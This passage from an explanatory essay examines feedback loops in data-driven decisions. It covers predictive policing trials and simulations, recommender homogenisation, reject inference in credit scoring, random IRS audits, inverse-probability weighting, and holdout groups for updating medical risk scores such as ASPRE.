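The urn model assumes that patrols discover crime but do not prevent it. If patrols deter burglars, recorded crime in a patrolled district may fall, and the program may send fewer officers there. Deterrence could therefore weaken or reverse the loop.

In the Oakland example with equal weights, a patrolled district supplies twice as many records as an unpatrolled one with the same crime. If each patrol prevented half the crime in the district it visited, the two would supply equal numbers, and the patrols would settle at the true share of 56.7 per cent. If patrols prevented more than half, the busier area would get too few patrols. But deterrence would not help a program that used only discovered incidents, because an unpatrolled district would still supply no records.

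Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested an algorithm like PredPol's in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Each day, the algorithm and a human analyst separately marked the 150-metre-wide boxes where they predicted the most burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Officers then received one of the two maps at random, without knowing whether it came from the algorithm or the analyst. The trial covered 510 days across the three divisions.

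In the Southwest division, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7 per cent of these crimes on days when officers did not receive the boxes and 3.9 per cent on days when they did, a fall of about 17 per cent. If patrols in the Oakland example prevented 17 per cent of crime, the busier area's share would settle at 58.8 per cent instead of 59.9, so the loop would be only slightly weaker. The Southwest percentages come from 46 and 38 crimes, and chance could easily explain the difference.

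Mohler and colleagues also estimate that patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4 per cent. They compared days with more and less patrol time in the boxes, but did not randomise that time. Officers went to the boxes when they had time to spare, and a day with more crime would have left them less of it. This alone could make crime appear lower on days with more patrols. The randomised comparison, between the algorithm's days and the analyst's, showed almost no difference in the Foothill division. Officers there used each map for 62 days, with 346 of the targeted crimes on the algorithm's days and 347 on the analyst's.

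Two of the researchers, Mohler and Brantingham, had co-founded PredPol, and three others were on its advisory board. Independent evidence is weaker. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a review of field tests, says that the research organisation RAND ran a randomised trial of another forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no meaningful drop in property crime.

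A later study, *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), had a better way to separate the effect of patrols from the effect of choosing risky places. In November 2019, a large American police agency added home and commercial burglary to the crimes that PredPol used for its daytime forecasts. PredPol kept calculating the boxes from its old forecasts but stopped sending them to officers. The study compared these boxes before the change, when officers received them, with those after it, when officers did not. Sending police to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes. Weaker evidence suggested that it also increased recorded traffic incidents.

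Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback loop depends on the type of crime. A forecast based on burglary might move police away from places where patrols had reduced it, while one based on traffic offences could keep sending them back to places where they had written tickets. Neither set of records would show how much crime there would have been without patrols.

### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

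In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) reexamined the Los Angeles trial for signs of bias. Arrests inside the boxes were about twice as common on the algorithm's days as on the analysts' days. The counts were 61 against 33 in Foothill, 57 against 34 in North Hollywood (adjusted for the number of days), and 208 against 102 in Southwest. Officers spent similar amounts of time in both sets of boxes, so the choice of places probably explains more of the difference than the amount of patrolling does.

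Across whole divisions, the number of arrests hardly changed. In Southwest it was slightly lower on the algorithm's days, at 2,702 against 2,840. The racial and ethnic mix of those arrested did not differ significantly between the two methods. Brantingham and colleagues note that their comparison cannot show whether arrests were biased under both.

The trial tested something different from the simulations, although its findings are sometimes set against them. The Los Angeles algorithm learned from reported burglaries and thefts, so the extra arrests in its boxes did not affect its next forecast. If it had learned from arrests, it would have received twice as many from its own boxes as from the analysts', which might have strengthened its predictions for those boxes. The trial therefore supports using reports instead of arrests, but it does not show that a system trained on arrests would be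 safe.

Randomising by day would also miss a slow feedback loop, because the algorithm and the analysts worked from the same growing body of crime records, and any distortion from earlier patrols would have affected both. To detect gradual drift, researchers would have needed to use different methods in separate areas for months or years.

A stable pattern of patrols is hard to interpret. In Southwest, 62 per cent of the algorithm's boxes were in the same places 30 days later, compared with 3 per cent of the analyst's. A runaway feedback loop could produce this stability, but so could a car park where thieves break into vehicles all year.

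### A simulation based on Baltimore's records

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used real crime records instead of invented rates. It simulated 300 days in Baltimore from January 2019 and compared PredPol's method with hot-spot policing, an older approach that sends officers where recorded crime has been densest. One version of the hot-spot method used a month of records, and another used a longer history, starting with a year.

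The researchers ran every method 20 times in each of eight settings, which differed in the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and whether the program learned from reported incidents as well as discovered ones. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting each crime there, two had a 75 per cent chance, and three had an 87.5 per cent chance.

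On average over the 300 days, PredPol's method detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings. In five, it also had the smallest gap between the average shares of police in Black and White neighbourhoods. But its patrols became less evenly spread between neighbourhoods in all eight settings, while this happened in six with the one-month hot-spot method and three with the long-term one. By the last day, the long-term method was the most accurate in six settings. A short trial could therefore favour a program that would do worse if police kept using it.

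The direction of the drift depended on the data. PredPol's method moved patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it learned from aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when all crimes were included. Lum and Isaac's result for drug crime in Oakland therefore does not reliably predict which residents a program will over-police elsewhere.

The main weakness is that Semsar and colleagues treated recorded crime as the truth. If police had overlooked crime in some neighbourhoods before 2019, a program that also overlooked it would appear accurate in the simulation. They also assumed that patrols prevented no crime and that every crime had the same 40 per cent chance of being reported, although reporting varies widely between places and types of crime.

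Real records also change with the seasons and with police policy, so it is hard to tell how much of the drift came from feedback. The researchers acknowledge that a longer simulation would not have solved this problem. None of their eight settings let the program learn from every crime regardless of where police went, a comparison that would have helped isolate the effect of feedback. The urn model is much less realistic, but its crime rates never change, so only feedback and chance can cause drift.

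### Measuring whether recommendations make people alike

Recommendation systems have a similar loop, since people choose mostly from what the system shows them and the system then learns from their choices. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users, each with a fixed true preference for every item, who chose one new item per round. Users could judge most of an item's value before choosing it, but they favoured items near the top of their list. An item in second place counted for 57 per cent as much as it would have in first place.

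The researchers knew each user's true preferences, so they could include an ideal recommender that ranked items by how much the user would enjoy them. They compared it with a random recommender and four realistic ones. In the main experiment, the realistic recommenders learned from ten rounds of random recommendations and then retrained after each of the next 90 rounds.

To measure how alike people's choices became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the person most similar to them according to the recommender. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen. If two users have each chosen 50 items and 10 are the same, the score is 10 / 90, or 11 per cent. With repeated retraining, all four realistic recommenders made paired users' choices more alike than the ideal recommender did, without a matching gain in enjoyment. After a single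 round of training, the effect was small and soon faded.

Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, got a different answer when they tried to repeat this work. The difference came from one line among hundreds in their program, where they had assumed that the pairs were people with similar true preferences. On this measure, two of the realistic recommenders made people less alike than the ideal one did.

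Both measures are reasonable, but they test different things. Pairing people by their true preferences shows whether those with similar tastes end up choosing the same things, which an ideal recommender should encourage. Pairing them by the recommender's own estimates selects people it already treats alike, who are therefore likely to see the same items. This second measure is thus not fully independent of the recommender, even though the researchers know everyone's true preferences.

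The original finding does not depend entirely on that choice. When Chaney and colleagues paired users at random, all four realistic recommenders still made people's choices more alike than the ideal one did. In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) also rebuilt the simulation with their own software and ran 400 trials. With the original measure, their results were similar to Chaney's. The evidence that retraining makes a whole population's choices more alike is therefore stronger than the evidence about people with similar tastes.

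Different definitions also help explain why the results of "filter bubble" simulations seem to conflict. Winecoff and colleagues compare four such studies. Some measure whether one person's choices narrow over time, and others measure whether different people's choices converge. One of the four found that recommendations kept each person's choices varied while making different people's choices more alike.

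Simulations can also show how much of a product's success is luck. In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2021) gave 4,000 simulated users fixed probabilities of choosing each of 200 items. When the system always recommended the item it predicted each user was most likely to choose, the same item could be very popular in one run and unpopular in another. Including some random recommendations made the results more stable and the system's predictions more accurate. A real company observes only one run, so it could easily conclude that an item is good when it became popular by luck.

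### From a possible loop to a real one

A simulation can prove that certain rules are enough to produce a result. The economist Thomas Schelling did this for segregation with a model in which people prefer to have some neighbours like themselves. The model is nothing like a real city, but Winecoff and colleagues consider it valuable because it shows that this preference alone can divide a neighbourhood. Similarly, the urn model disproves the idea that collecting more data will always correct a biased forecast, since one counterexample is enough and it does not have to be realistic.

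Proving that a loop exists in a particular city requires measurements from that city. Researchers would need to know how much of the program's data comes from incidents that police discover, how many more incidents police record when they patrol a place more often, and how much crime those patrols prevent. They would also need to know whether patrols change how residents report crime. Jabri's study provides some of this evidence for one police agency, but its estimates may not apply to an agency that patrols differently or forecasts other crimes.

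## Random decisions in lending, tax audits and recommendations

A simulation can show that a lender's records could mislead it, but finding out whether they do requires evidence about real applicants. Ordinary lending does not produce that evidence, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay or default. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications made to LendingClub, an American online lender, in 2012. LendingClub refused 337,277 of them, or 86 per cent, so these have no repayment record. About 16 per cent of the borrowers it accepted defaulted.

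A lender can correct a model that is too generous to a group because it makes the loans and sees the defaults. If the model is too harsh, the lender never makes the loans that would reveal the error. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) shows mathematically that a lender that never tests applicants below its cut-off score can end up with a cut-off that is too high.

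Suppose a model estimates that 15 per cent of a certain group would default, when the true figure is 6 per cent. The lender lends $1,000 at a time, earns $80 on each loan repaid and loses $600 on each default. It breaks even at a default rate of 11.8 per cent (80 / 680), so it refuses everyone in the group.

To check, the lender accepts 400 people from the group at random, and about 24 of them default. The standard error of the measured rate, its typical chance error, is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 400), or about 1.2 percentage points. The measured rate will usually fall between 3.7 and 8.3 per cent, far below the model's 15. A test of only 50 people might not rule out the model's figure. If 3 of them defaulted, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1 to 17 per cent.

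The 24 defaults cost $14,400, but the 376 good loans earn about $30,000, so the lender makes money while finding out that its model was wrong. If the model had been right, 60 defaults would have cost $36,000 and the good loans would have earned $27,200, a loss of $8,800. The lender has to risk that loss before it knows whether the model is right. It must also choose the 400 applicants at random. If loan officers picked the applicants who looked most reliable, the test would measure the default rate of only that group.

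### A lender that accepted almost everyone

Few lenders have run such a test and let researchers see the results. One British lender did so in 1997, and *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) analysed its records of 12,208 applicants. The lender accepted virtually all of them but noted the third or so it would normally have refused. *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) reports that the lender occasionally absorbed the cost of poor applicants to get data on people it would usually turn down. An applicant counted as bad if the lender sent the account for debt recovery within 12 months.

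Crook and Banasik built a scoring model from the 2,540 Scottish applicants and used it to rank the 9,668 from England and Wales. Even in the lowest-scoring fifth, 45 per cent were good payers. A lender that refused this group would have avoided many bad loans, but it would never have learned that 868 of the people it refused would have kept up their payments.

The researchers then imagined lenders with different cut-offs. For each cut-off, they trained a new model on the applicants above it and tested the model twice, on other applicants above the cut-off and on a sample of all applicants.

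| Share of applicants accepted | Correct predictions, accepted applicants only | Correct predictions, all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.3% | 70.2% |
| 40% | 83.4% | 70.6% |
| 60% | 79.2% | 72.0% |
| 80% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 73.7% | 73.7% |

The strictest lender would have thought its model was right nine times out of ten, when it was right only seven times out of ten across all applicants. About 89 per cent of the top fifth were good payers, so a rule that predicted "good" for everyone in that group would have done almost as well as the model.

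The missing repayment data harmed the models less than it harmed the tests of them. Knowing how every applicant repaid raised the strictest lender's accuracy only from 70.2 to 73.7 per cent. The researchers could get about two-thirds of that gain by knowing just the share of bad payers among all applicants, which let them set a better cutoff between "good" and "bad" predictions. A fairly small random sample of applicants is enough to estimate that share.

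The gain was even smaller at the lender's real cut-off, where Banasik, Crook and Thomas (2003), in *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models*, found only a minimal difference in accuracy between a model built on accepted applicants and one built on all applicants. Banasik and Crook later suggested that the lender's ordinary records already contained plenty of evidence about bad payers, because it normally accepted two-thirds of applicants and nearly 30 per cent of those were bad payers. A lender as selective as LendingClub could not assume that its records would contain as much evidence.

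### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Random lending is expensive, so lenders often estimate the missing outcomes instead, which is called reject inference. One common method gives extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble refused ones. If a lender accepted 20 of the 100 people in some range of scores, each of the 20 counts as five. The method assumes that accepted and refused people with similar scores repay at the same rate. It also needs some accepted people in every range. LendingClub required a minimum credit score of 660 in 2012, so no weighting of its borrowers can represent people with lower scores.

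Crook and Banasik knew the true outcomes, so they could check whether the weighting worked. They measured how often each model ranked a randomly chosen good payer above a randomly chosen bad one. For the strictest lender, weighting reduced this from 78 to 74 per cent. They also tried extrapolation, which they called "both useless and harmless". This method uses the model of accepted applicants to label the refused ones as good or bad, then trains a new model on all applicants.

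Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, a study of small loans made in Spain by Monedo, a financial technology company. They had 2,409 variables for each applicant, compared with Crook and Banasik's 46, and data on 1,967 loans that Monedo had approved at random. Of the randomly approved loans, 66 per cent went bad, meaning that the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 39 per cent of the loans that Monedo had approved in the normal way.

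These figures suggest that Monedo's model was useful but refused many good payers. If the company normally accepted 30 per cent of applicants, the middle of its historical range, about 78 per cent of those it refused would have been bad payers and 22 per cent good.

Kozodoi and colleagues tested nine ways of correcting a model for the missing outcomes. Five did worse on the random loans than ignoring refused applicants. The worst was to label every refused applicant as bad, which some lenders do. The researchers' own method did best. It leaves out refused applicants who are very unlike anyone the lender has accepted, and adds to the training data only those whose outcomes a simple model can predict with confidence. When the lender accepted between 20 and 40 per cent of applicants, this method reduced the share of bad loans from 23.9 to 22.1 per cent.

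*Combating Sampling Bias* also reports success with labelling some refused applicants, including early results from a model in use. It finds that a lender could approve up to 8.8 per cent more loans at a similar default rate. These gains are worth having in a competitive market, but they only slightly contradict the earlier work. Kozodoi and colleagues themselves describe reject inference as a hard problem with modest potential.

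They expect better testing to help more. Their method gives each refused applicant an imaginary outcome, drawn at random using the default probability that an existing model estimated. It then measures the new model's accuracy on accepted and refused applicants together, and averages the result over many draws. On a common accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, testing on accepted applicants alone gave a result that differed by about 0.12 from the result on the random loans. Adding the imaginary outcomes reduced this error to about 0.01.

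But the imaginary outcomes come from the lender's own model, so they are not an independent signal. In the earlier example, 15 per cent of the wrongly refused group would receive an imaginary default, and the test would not reveal the error. In simulations, the method still beat testing on accepted applicants alone, even when the researchers badly corrupted the estimates, so it may be a sensible stopgap. The researchers could tell that it worked at Monedo only because they had the random loans.

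### Random tax audits

Tax authorities face the same problem, because they find errors only in the returns they examine. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long used an algorithm that predicts which taxpayers have misreported their income, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022). The IRS audited about 1 per cent of individual returns in 2010 and 0.5 per cent in 2016.

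The IRS also audits a random sample of returns through its National Research Program to learn about those it would not otherwise examine. It divides taxpayers into categories, such as the self-employed, and draws returns at random within each. The samples for tax years 2017 and 2019 contained more than 10,900 returns, according to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *TIGTA Finds IRS Audit Selection Process Flawed But Not Politically Motivated* (2022).

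The random audits showed the IRS where tax goes unpaid, but the agency did not fully act on that evidence when it planned where to look, much as the Colombian police captains ignored reporting rates. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, criticised the IRS's plan for spending tens of billions of dollars in new funds because it had no clear link to estimates of unpaid tax. The plan did not address people who run their own unincorporated businesses, although they are one of the largest sources of unpaid tax.

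The audits also have a serious flaw because examiners miss some unpaid tax. GAO reports that IRS statisticians estimate the undetected amount and add it to what examiners found. For 2014 to 2016, this raised the estimate of tax lost each year through individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion. Nearly half of the total therefore comes from a statistical adjustment whose causes the IRS had not analysed. Random selection removes bias in who gets audited, but not in what examiners notice. If examiners find it easier to catch a false deduction than hidden cash income, a model that learns from their results will underestimate underreporting by people who are paid in cash.

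The IRS has begun to use AI to choose the research sample, so that fewer audits go to returns with nothing wrong. The sample can still represent all returns if each one has some chance of selection and the IRS records that chance. An audited return that had a 1 in 2,000 chance would count as 2,000 returns, and one that had a 1 in 50,000 chance would count as 50,000. If the model reduced some group's chance to zero, the research program would miss any errors in that group's returns, just as ordinary audits miss errors in returns they never select. In May 2025, officials said that work on a process for validating the models was on hold, though by August the IRS had documented how the models set risk levels.

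Outsiders also must be able to verify that a random draw was random. In 2022 it emerged that the IRS's random audit sample had included both James Comey and Andrew McCabe, two former leaders of the FBI whom President Trump had attacked. *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022), a review by TIGTA, the Treasury's tax inspectorate, then examined how returns were selected. The inspectors had to examine the process because any two people can be drawn by chance, so the names alone could not show whether the draw was random. According to Chamberlain Hrdlicka's summary, the IRS had drawn its original samples at random and had controls that made it hard to pick out a particular person.

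Random audits also depend on a budget. The IRS division that handles small businesses and the self-employed started no new audits from March 2025 until the end of the fiscal year, according to the tax news site Taxgirl (2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the research group that draws the random samples lost 63 employees who had worked on AI.

### Exploration traffic and recorded probabilities

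Random decisions do far less harm in recommendation systems than in lending or tax audits, because a bad video wastes only a few seconds of a viewer's time. A site can make a small share of its decisions, called exploration traffic, at random with known probabilities. This gives it outcomes for options its model would not choose. If the site records the probability of every choice, it can also use the results to estimate how well a different recommender would have done.

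The method is inverse-probability weighting. Suppose that the site made n recommendations. For recommendation i, let xᵢ be the user, aᵢ the item, pᵢ the recorded probability of showing it, and rᵢ the reward, such as 1 if the user watched to the end and 0 otherwise. If the new recommender would have shown that item with probability π(aᵢ | xᵢ), its estimated average reward is

V = (1/n) Σ rᵢ π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ

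Items that the old system rarely showed get more weight, which makes up for their scarcity in the records. Ensign and colleagues devised a repair for police data that uses the same logic.

A site's current system might show video A 90 per cent of the time and video B 10 per cent. In 1,000 recommendations, 180 of the 900 people who see A finish it, and 40 of the 100 who see B do, so the overall completion rate is 22 per cent. A new system would show A 20 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent. Each completed viewing of A then has a weight of 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.22, and each completed viewing of B has a weight of 0.8 / 0.1, or 8. Without running the new system, the site can estimate its completion rate as (180 × 0.22 + 40 × 8) / 1,000, or 36 per cent.

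However, a few records can dominate the result. One more completed viewing of B would raise the estimate by 0.8 points. The estimate's standard error is about 4.9 points, compared with 1.5 if the site had tested the new system directly on 1,000 people. Matching that precision would take more than ten times as many records. If the old system had shown B only 1 per cent of the time, the standard error would be about 16 points, and if it had never shown B, the site could not make an estimate. Exploration traffic helps by keeping the probability of showing each item from becoming too small.

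The recorded probabilities also have to be right. If the site recorded 10 per cent for B when the true probability was 5 per cent, each viewing of B would get half the weight it should. Many public datasets contain no recorded probabilities, so researchers estimate them from the same data they are trying to correct.

### Random songs, coats and videos

Several companies have released records of how people responded to randomly chosen items. Yahoo asked 5,400 users of its music service to rate ten randomly chosen songs each, and also released 311,704 ratings from ordinary use. In a smaller dataset called Coat, 290 people each rated 24 coats they chose themselves and 16 that the researchers picked at random. Researchers can train a recommender on the ordinary ratings and test it on the random ones.

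In *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) used both datasets to compare 104 versions of common recommenders. The versions ranked in a different order on ordinary records than on random ratings. One likely reason is that a new recommender scores better on ordinary records if it resembles the old one. If the old system promoted popular songs, most of the ratings are for popular songs, and a recommender that favours them will score well.

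A small share of the data can change which of two recommenders scores higher. On 200,018 ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, one recommender had an average score of 0.373 and another 0.369. But the second did better on 99 per cent of the ratings. The other 1 per cent concerned only four films, which the site had probably shown very often, and the first recommender did so much better on these that its overall average was higher. When Jadidinejad and colleagues scored the two groups of films separately and weighted the results by group size, the second recommender scored higher.

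MovieLens has no random ratings, so this example cannot prove which recommender people would have preferred. On the Yahoo and Coat data, which do have random ratings, the researchers' method agreed with those ratings better than the standard test did, by 14 per cent on Yahoo and 40 per cent on Coat. Inverse-probability weighting did not change the order of the two film recommenders, but it had to use estimated probabilities and might have done better with recorded ones.

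MovieLens also shows signs of the loop in a real service. The site asks new users to rate 15 films before it tailors its recommendations to them. Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Correcting the User Feedback-Loop Bias for Recommendation Systems*, found that average ratings jumped at the sixteenth film and then slowly declined. They suggest that the site recommended the best-rated films first. A model that learned mostly from later ratings would overestimate how much people like films in general. But the first 15 ratings are only roughly random, because people tend to rate films they have chosen to see.

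The largest of these datasets with full user histories comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users. In *KuaiRand*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) describe how the company selected 7,583 videos after removing advertisements and other spam. For about two weeks in April and May 2022, the app sometimes replaced one video in certain users' recommendation lists with a random one from this pool. It recorded 12 kinds of response, including likes and viewing time. The published data cover 27,285 users and 1,186,059 random exposures, as well as about 322 million ordinary recommendations over a month.

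That is an average of 156 random exposures for each video and 43 for each user. If a fifth of viewers like a video, the share estimated from 156 exposures has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. But each user saw fewer than 1 per cent of the random videos, so the data show what people like on average much better than they show what a particular person likes.

The experiment began with more than 200,000 users, but Gao and colleagues kept only those who had seen at least ten random videos. People who use the app a lot were more likely to reach ten, so the results describe heavy users best. The random videos also came from a pool that was tiny compared with the 32 million videos in the ordinary records. The company kept the probability of inserting a random video secret for commercial reasons, so it is harder for outsiders to weight the random and ordinary records exactly when combining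 them.

### Who pays, and what randomness cannot undo

Random lending can hurt the people who receive the loans. About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 randomly approved borrowers fell at least three months behind, roughly 530 more than would have at the rate of its usual customers. The company lost money, and those borrowers had debts and perhaps damaged credit records. A lender can limit the harm by offering smaller loans first, as *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* proposes, but this gives weaker evidence, because someone who repays a very small loan may still default on a large one. A lender could also test only people just below its cut-off, but it would learn nothing about those further below it.

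A random audit puts an honest taxpayer through weeks of paperwork, and nobody can decline it. Random audits are easier to defend when the results make later audits fairer, so there is reason to object when an agency collects the data and does not use them. In recommendation the harm to each person is small, but Kuaishou's users did not know about the experiment. Telling them beforehand might have changed how they responded to an odd video, but the company could have told them afterwards. Companies have their own reasons to keep such tests small, since random items annoy users and reduce revenue, as Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in *Bounding System-Induced Biases in Recommender Systems with A Randomized Dataset*.

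Liu and colleagues also distinguish biases that come from the system's choice of items from biases that come from users, such as a tendency to follow other people's opinions. Random exposure removes most of the first kind and leaves the second, but past recommendations may have caused some of the bias that remains. For example, someone whose app has shown them football clips for three years may skip a randomly chosen clip of an orchestra and watch one of a goal. Both responses reflect the person's genuine taste, which the app's recommendations may have helped to form.

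Chaney and colleagues could not study this effect in their simulation, because the simulated users' preferences never changed. Showing real users more random videos would not reveal it either, because the recommender would already have influenced the people watching. To measure it, a company would need to compare its users with similar people it had kept away from the recommender for a long time. Lending has a milder version of this problem. If years of refusals have pushed a group towards expensive lenders, its members may be deeper in debt when they finally get a random loan, and their default rate will partly reflect the earlier refusals.

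### Random answers from a language model

A language model usually picks each token at random according to probabilities it computes, so its developer can record the probability of every answer shown to a user or a paid rater. In principle, the developer could then use inverse-probability weighting to estimate, from ratings of one model's answers, how people would rate the next model's.

In practice the weights quickly become unmanageable, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the new model gives each token in a 200-token answer a probability 5 per cent higher than the old model did, the answer's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. One such rating could outweigh thousands of others. The method is more practical when the choice is between a few complete answers.

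Suppose a company generates eight answers to each question and normally shows the one its reward model scores highest. It could instead show one of the eight at random in 2 per cent of conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, about 250 would then contain the answer the reward model ranked last. If users liked those answers as much as the top-ranked ones, the company would know that the ranking did not reflect their preferences.

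All eight answers would still come from the same model, so the test would miss better answers that the model almost never produces. Mixing in answers from other models or from people, with recorded probabilities, is a better option than choosing words uniformly at random, which would produce gibberish.

Ratings are also weaker evidence than loan repayments, because a default is a fact about the loan, while a rating is someone's opinion of an answer. A rater who doesn't spot a confident mistake may rate it highly, much as a tax examiner may overlook hidden income. Choosing the answers at random does not correct these errors.

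## People kept outside the system, and how many are needed

Random decisions can show how people respond to a song or a loan today, but not how they would have behaved if the system had never influenced them. To find that out, an organisation needs a holdout group of people whom it randomly keeps away from the system, or from its updates, and compares with everyone else. An ordinary A/B test also compares random groups, but it usually tests one change and ends within weeks. A holdout group stays in place through successive changes, so it measures their cumulative effect.

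That effect can differ from the total of the separate test results. Two features might each raise viewing time by 1 per cent when tested separately but raise it by only 1 per cent together, because they fill the same spare minutes. Companies also tend to launch the changes that tested best, some of which did well by luck. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* describes the alternative, in which the company withholds all the new features from a small percentage of users and compares them with users who have them all.

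LinkedIn excluded 2 per cent of its members from more than 100 experiments over several months, according to *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022). By early November 2021, the changes had increased job and page views but worsened a measure of gender representation. By January the increases were larger and the harm to representation had faded, although the estimates were still negative. The excluded members were still using the older LinkedIn, so the comparison could not show how years of earlier recommendations had affected them.

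### Medical scores that hide the risk they reduce

A policing forecast can create the records that seem to confirm it, but a medical risk score can lead to treatment that makes the score look wrong. Doctors treat the patients with high scores, the treatment prevents some of the illness, and a model retrained on the results underestimates how much danger these patients were in.

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 patients with a certain profile would have a heart attack without the score. The score correctly puts their risk at 20 per cent, and doctors give everyone above 15 per cent a drug that halves the risk. Only 100 patients then have a heart attack. The retrained score puts the risk at 10 per cent, doctors stop prescribing the drug, and 200 of the next 1,000 patients have a heart attack.

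*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) points out that the score can also settle at a wrong value. In its example, a patient's risk is 50 per cent without treatment and 10 per cent with it, and doctors treat in proportion to the score. A score of 30 per cent could lead to just enough treatment to make the risk 30 per cent. The score would then match the records perfectly, even though the patient received too little treatment.

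Let f(x) be the risk for a patient with characteristics x when doctors have no score, and g(x) the risk when they use one. Doctors need f to decide whom to treat, but once the score is in use the records show only g. If 10 per cent of treated patients have a heart attack, f could be 20 per cent if the drug halves the risk, or 12 per cent if the drug is much weaker. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that f remains uncertain even if researchers know exactly how the score's average benefit depends on its accuracy.

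Records of who received treatment are of limited help. Untreated patients are not a fair sample, because doctors left them untreated for a reason. If doctors treat everyone with a high score, there are no untreated high-scoring patients to learn from. Doctors may also respond to things the records omit, such as how frail a patient looks. Patients whose doctors choose not to use the score could serve as a natural holdout group, but only if both the patients and the doctors are typical.

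The researchers therefore propose a holdout group of patients whose doctors treat them without seeing the score. They would train the next version of the score only on data from this group.

### Choosing the size of the group

A small holdout group produces an inaccurate score for everyone else, while a large one deprives many people of a useful score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

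ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

N is the total number of people and n is the number in the holdout group. The average cost per person is k₁ without a score and k₂(n) with a score trained on n people. Cost can be anything a health service wants to reduce, such as deaths or cases of a disease.

The held-out group has a single best size if four conditions hold. The average cost for held-out people must not depend on how many there are. Training the score on more people must improve it, and each additional person must improve it less than the one before. A score trained on very few people must be worse than ordinary care, and one trained on enough people must be better. At the best size, the cost of holding out one more person, k₁ − k₂(n), equals the benefit to everyone else of a slightly more accurate score.

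The researchers applied this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. A score called ASPRE estimates the risk early in pregnancy and helps doctors decide who should take aspirin, which makes pre-eclampsia less likely but has slight risks. The researchers assumed a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new version of the score every five years, so N was 400,000. They also assumed that doctors would give aspirin to the tenth of women with the highest estimated risk. Without the score, that tenth would include only about a fifth of the women who go on to develop pre-eclampsia.

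The best holdout size was 10,271 women, or 2.6 per cent of the total, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A more flexible method gave 13,313. The expected number of cases over five years was almost the same with both methods, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little between these two values. The researchers recommend a larger group when in doubt, because the expected number of cases can rise faster when the group is too small than when it is too large.

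Without the score there would be about 8,800 or 9,400 cases, depending on which of the paper's two estimates of k₁ is right. By the same arithmetic, 17 to 32 of the held-out women would develop pre-eclampsia because their doctors did not have the score. These figures are rough because the original patient data were not public, so the researchers used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with n.

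### How costs grow with the population

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compare the holdout method with never updating the score and with retraining it on treated patients. They measure the excess cost, meaning the cost above that of a score that always gives the true risk. If N people arrive each year, and the score is updated every δ years using n held-out people each time, the yearly excess cost is roughly

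A n/δ + B N/n + C N δ

where A, B and C are constants. The first term is the cost to the people held out, the second comes from training on a limited sample, and the third from the score going out of date between updates. If n grows in proportion to N^(1/3) and δ shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3), all three terms grow as N^(2/3).

With eight times the population, a health service would hold out twice as many people at each update and update twice as often. The excess cost would rise fourfold, and the share of people held out would halve. Without a holdout group, the excess cost would rise at least eightfold, because a larger population does not remove the bias in the score and the average cost per person stays about the same.

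The advantage in growth rate holds only if updates become more frequent as the population grows. With a fixed interval, such as ASPRE's five years, the third term grows in proportion to N even with a holdout group. But if the interval is short enough, the total cost still approaches that of an ideal method that could observe patients under ordinary care without withholding the score from anyone.

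The proof also assumes that the true risk drifts gradually, that a score's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, and that the excess cost is proportional to that error. People must arrive at a steady average rate, and their outcomes must be independent. If the model is too simple to represent the true risk, its error will eventually stop falling and the excess cost will grow in proportion to N. The researchers accept that a method without a holdout group could have a lower cost where there is no drift or where records are detailed enough to reveal the effect of treatment, but they claim that either condition is rare in medicine.

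### What long experiments have found on large platforms

Online companies could keep some people outside a system for years with little risk to those people's health, but they seldom do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Tests typically last three days to three months, and most participants thought effects rarely change direction later. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time.

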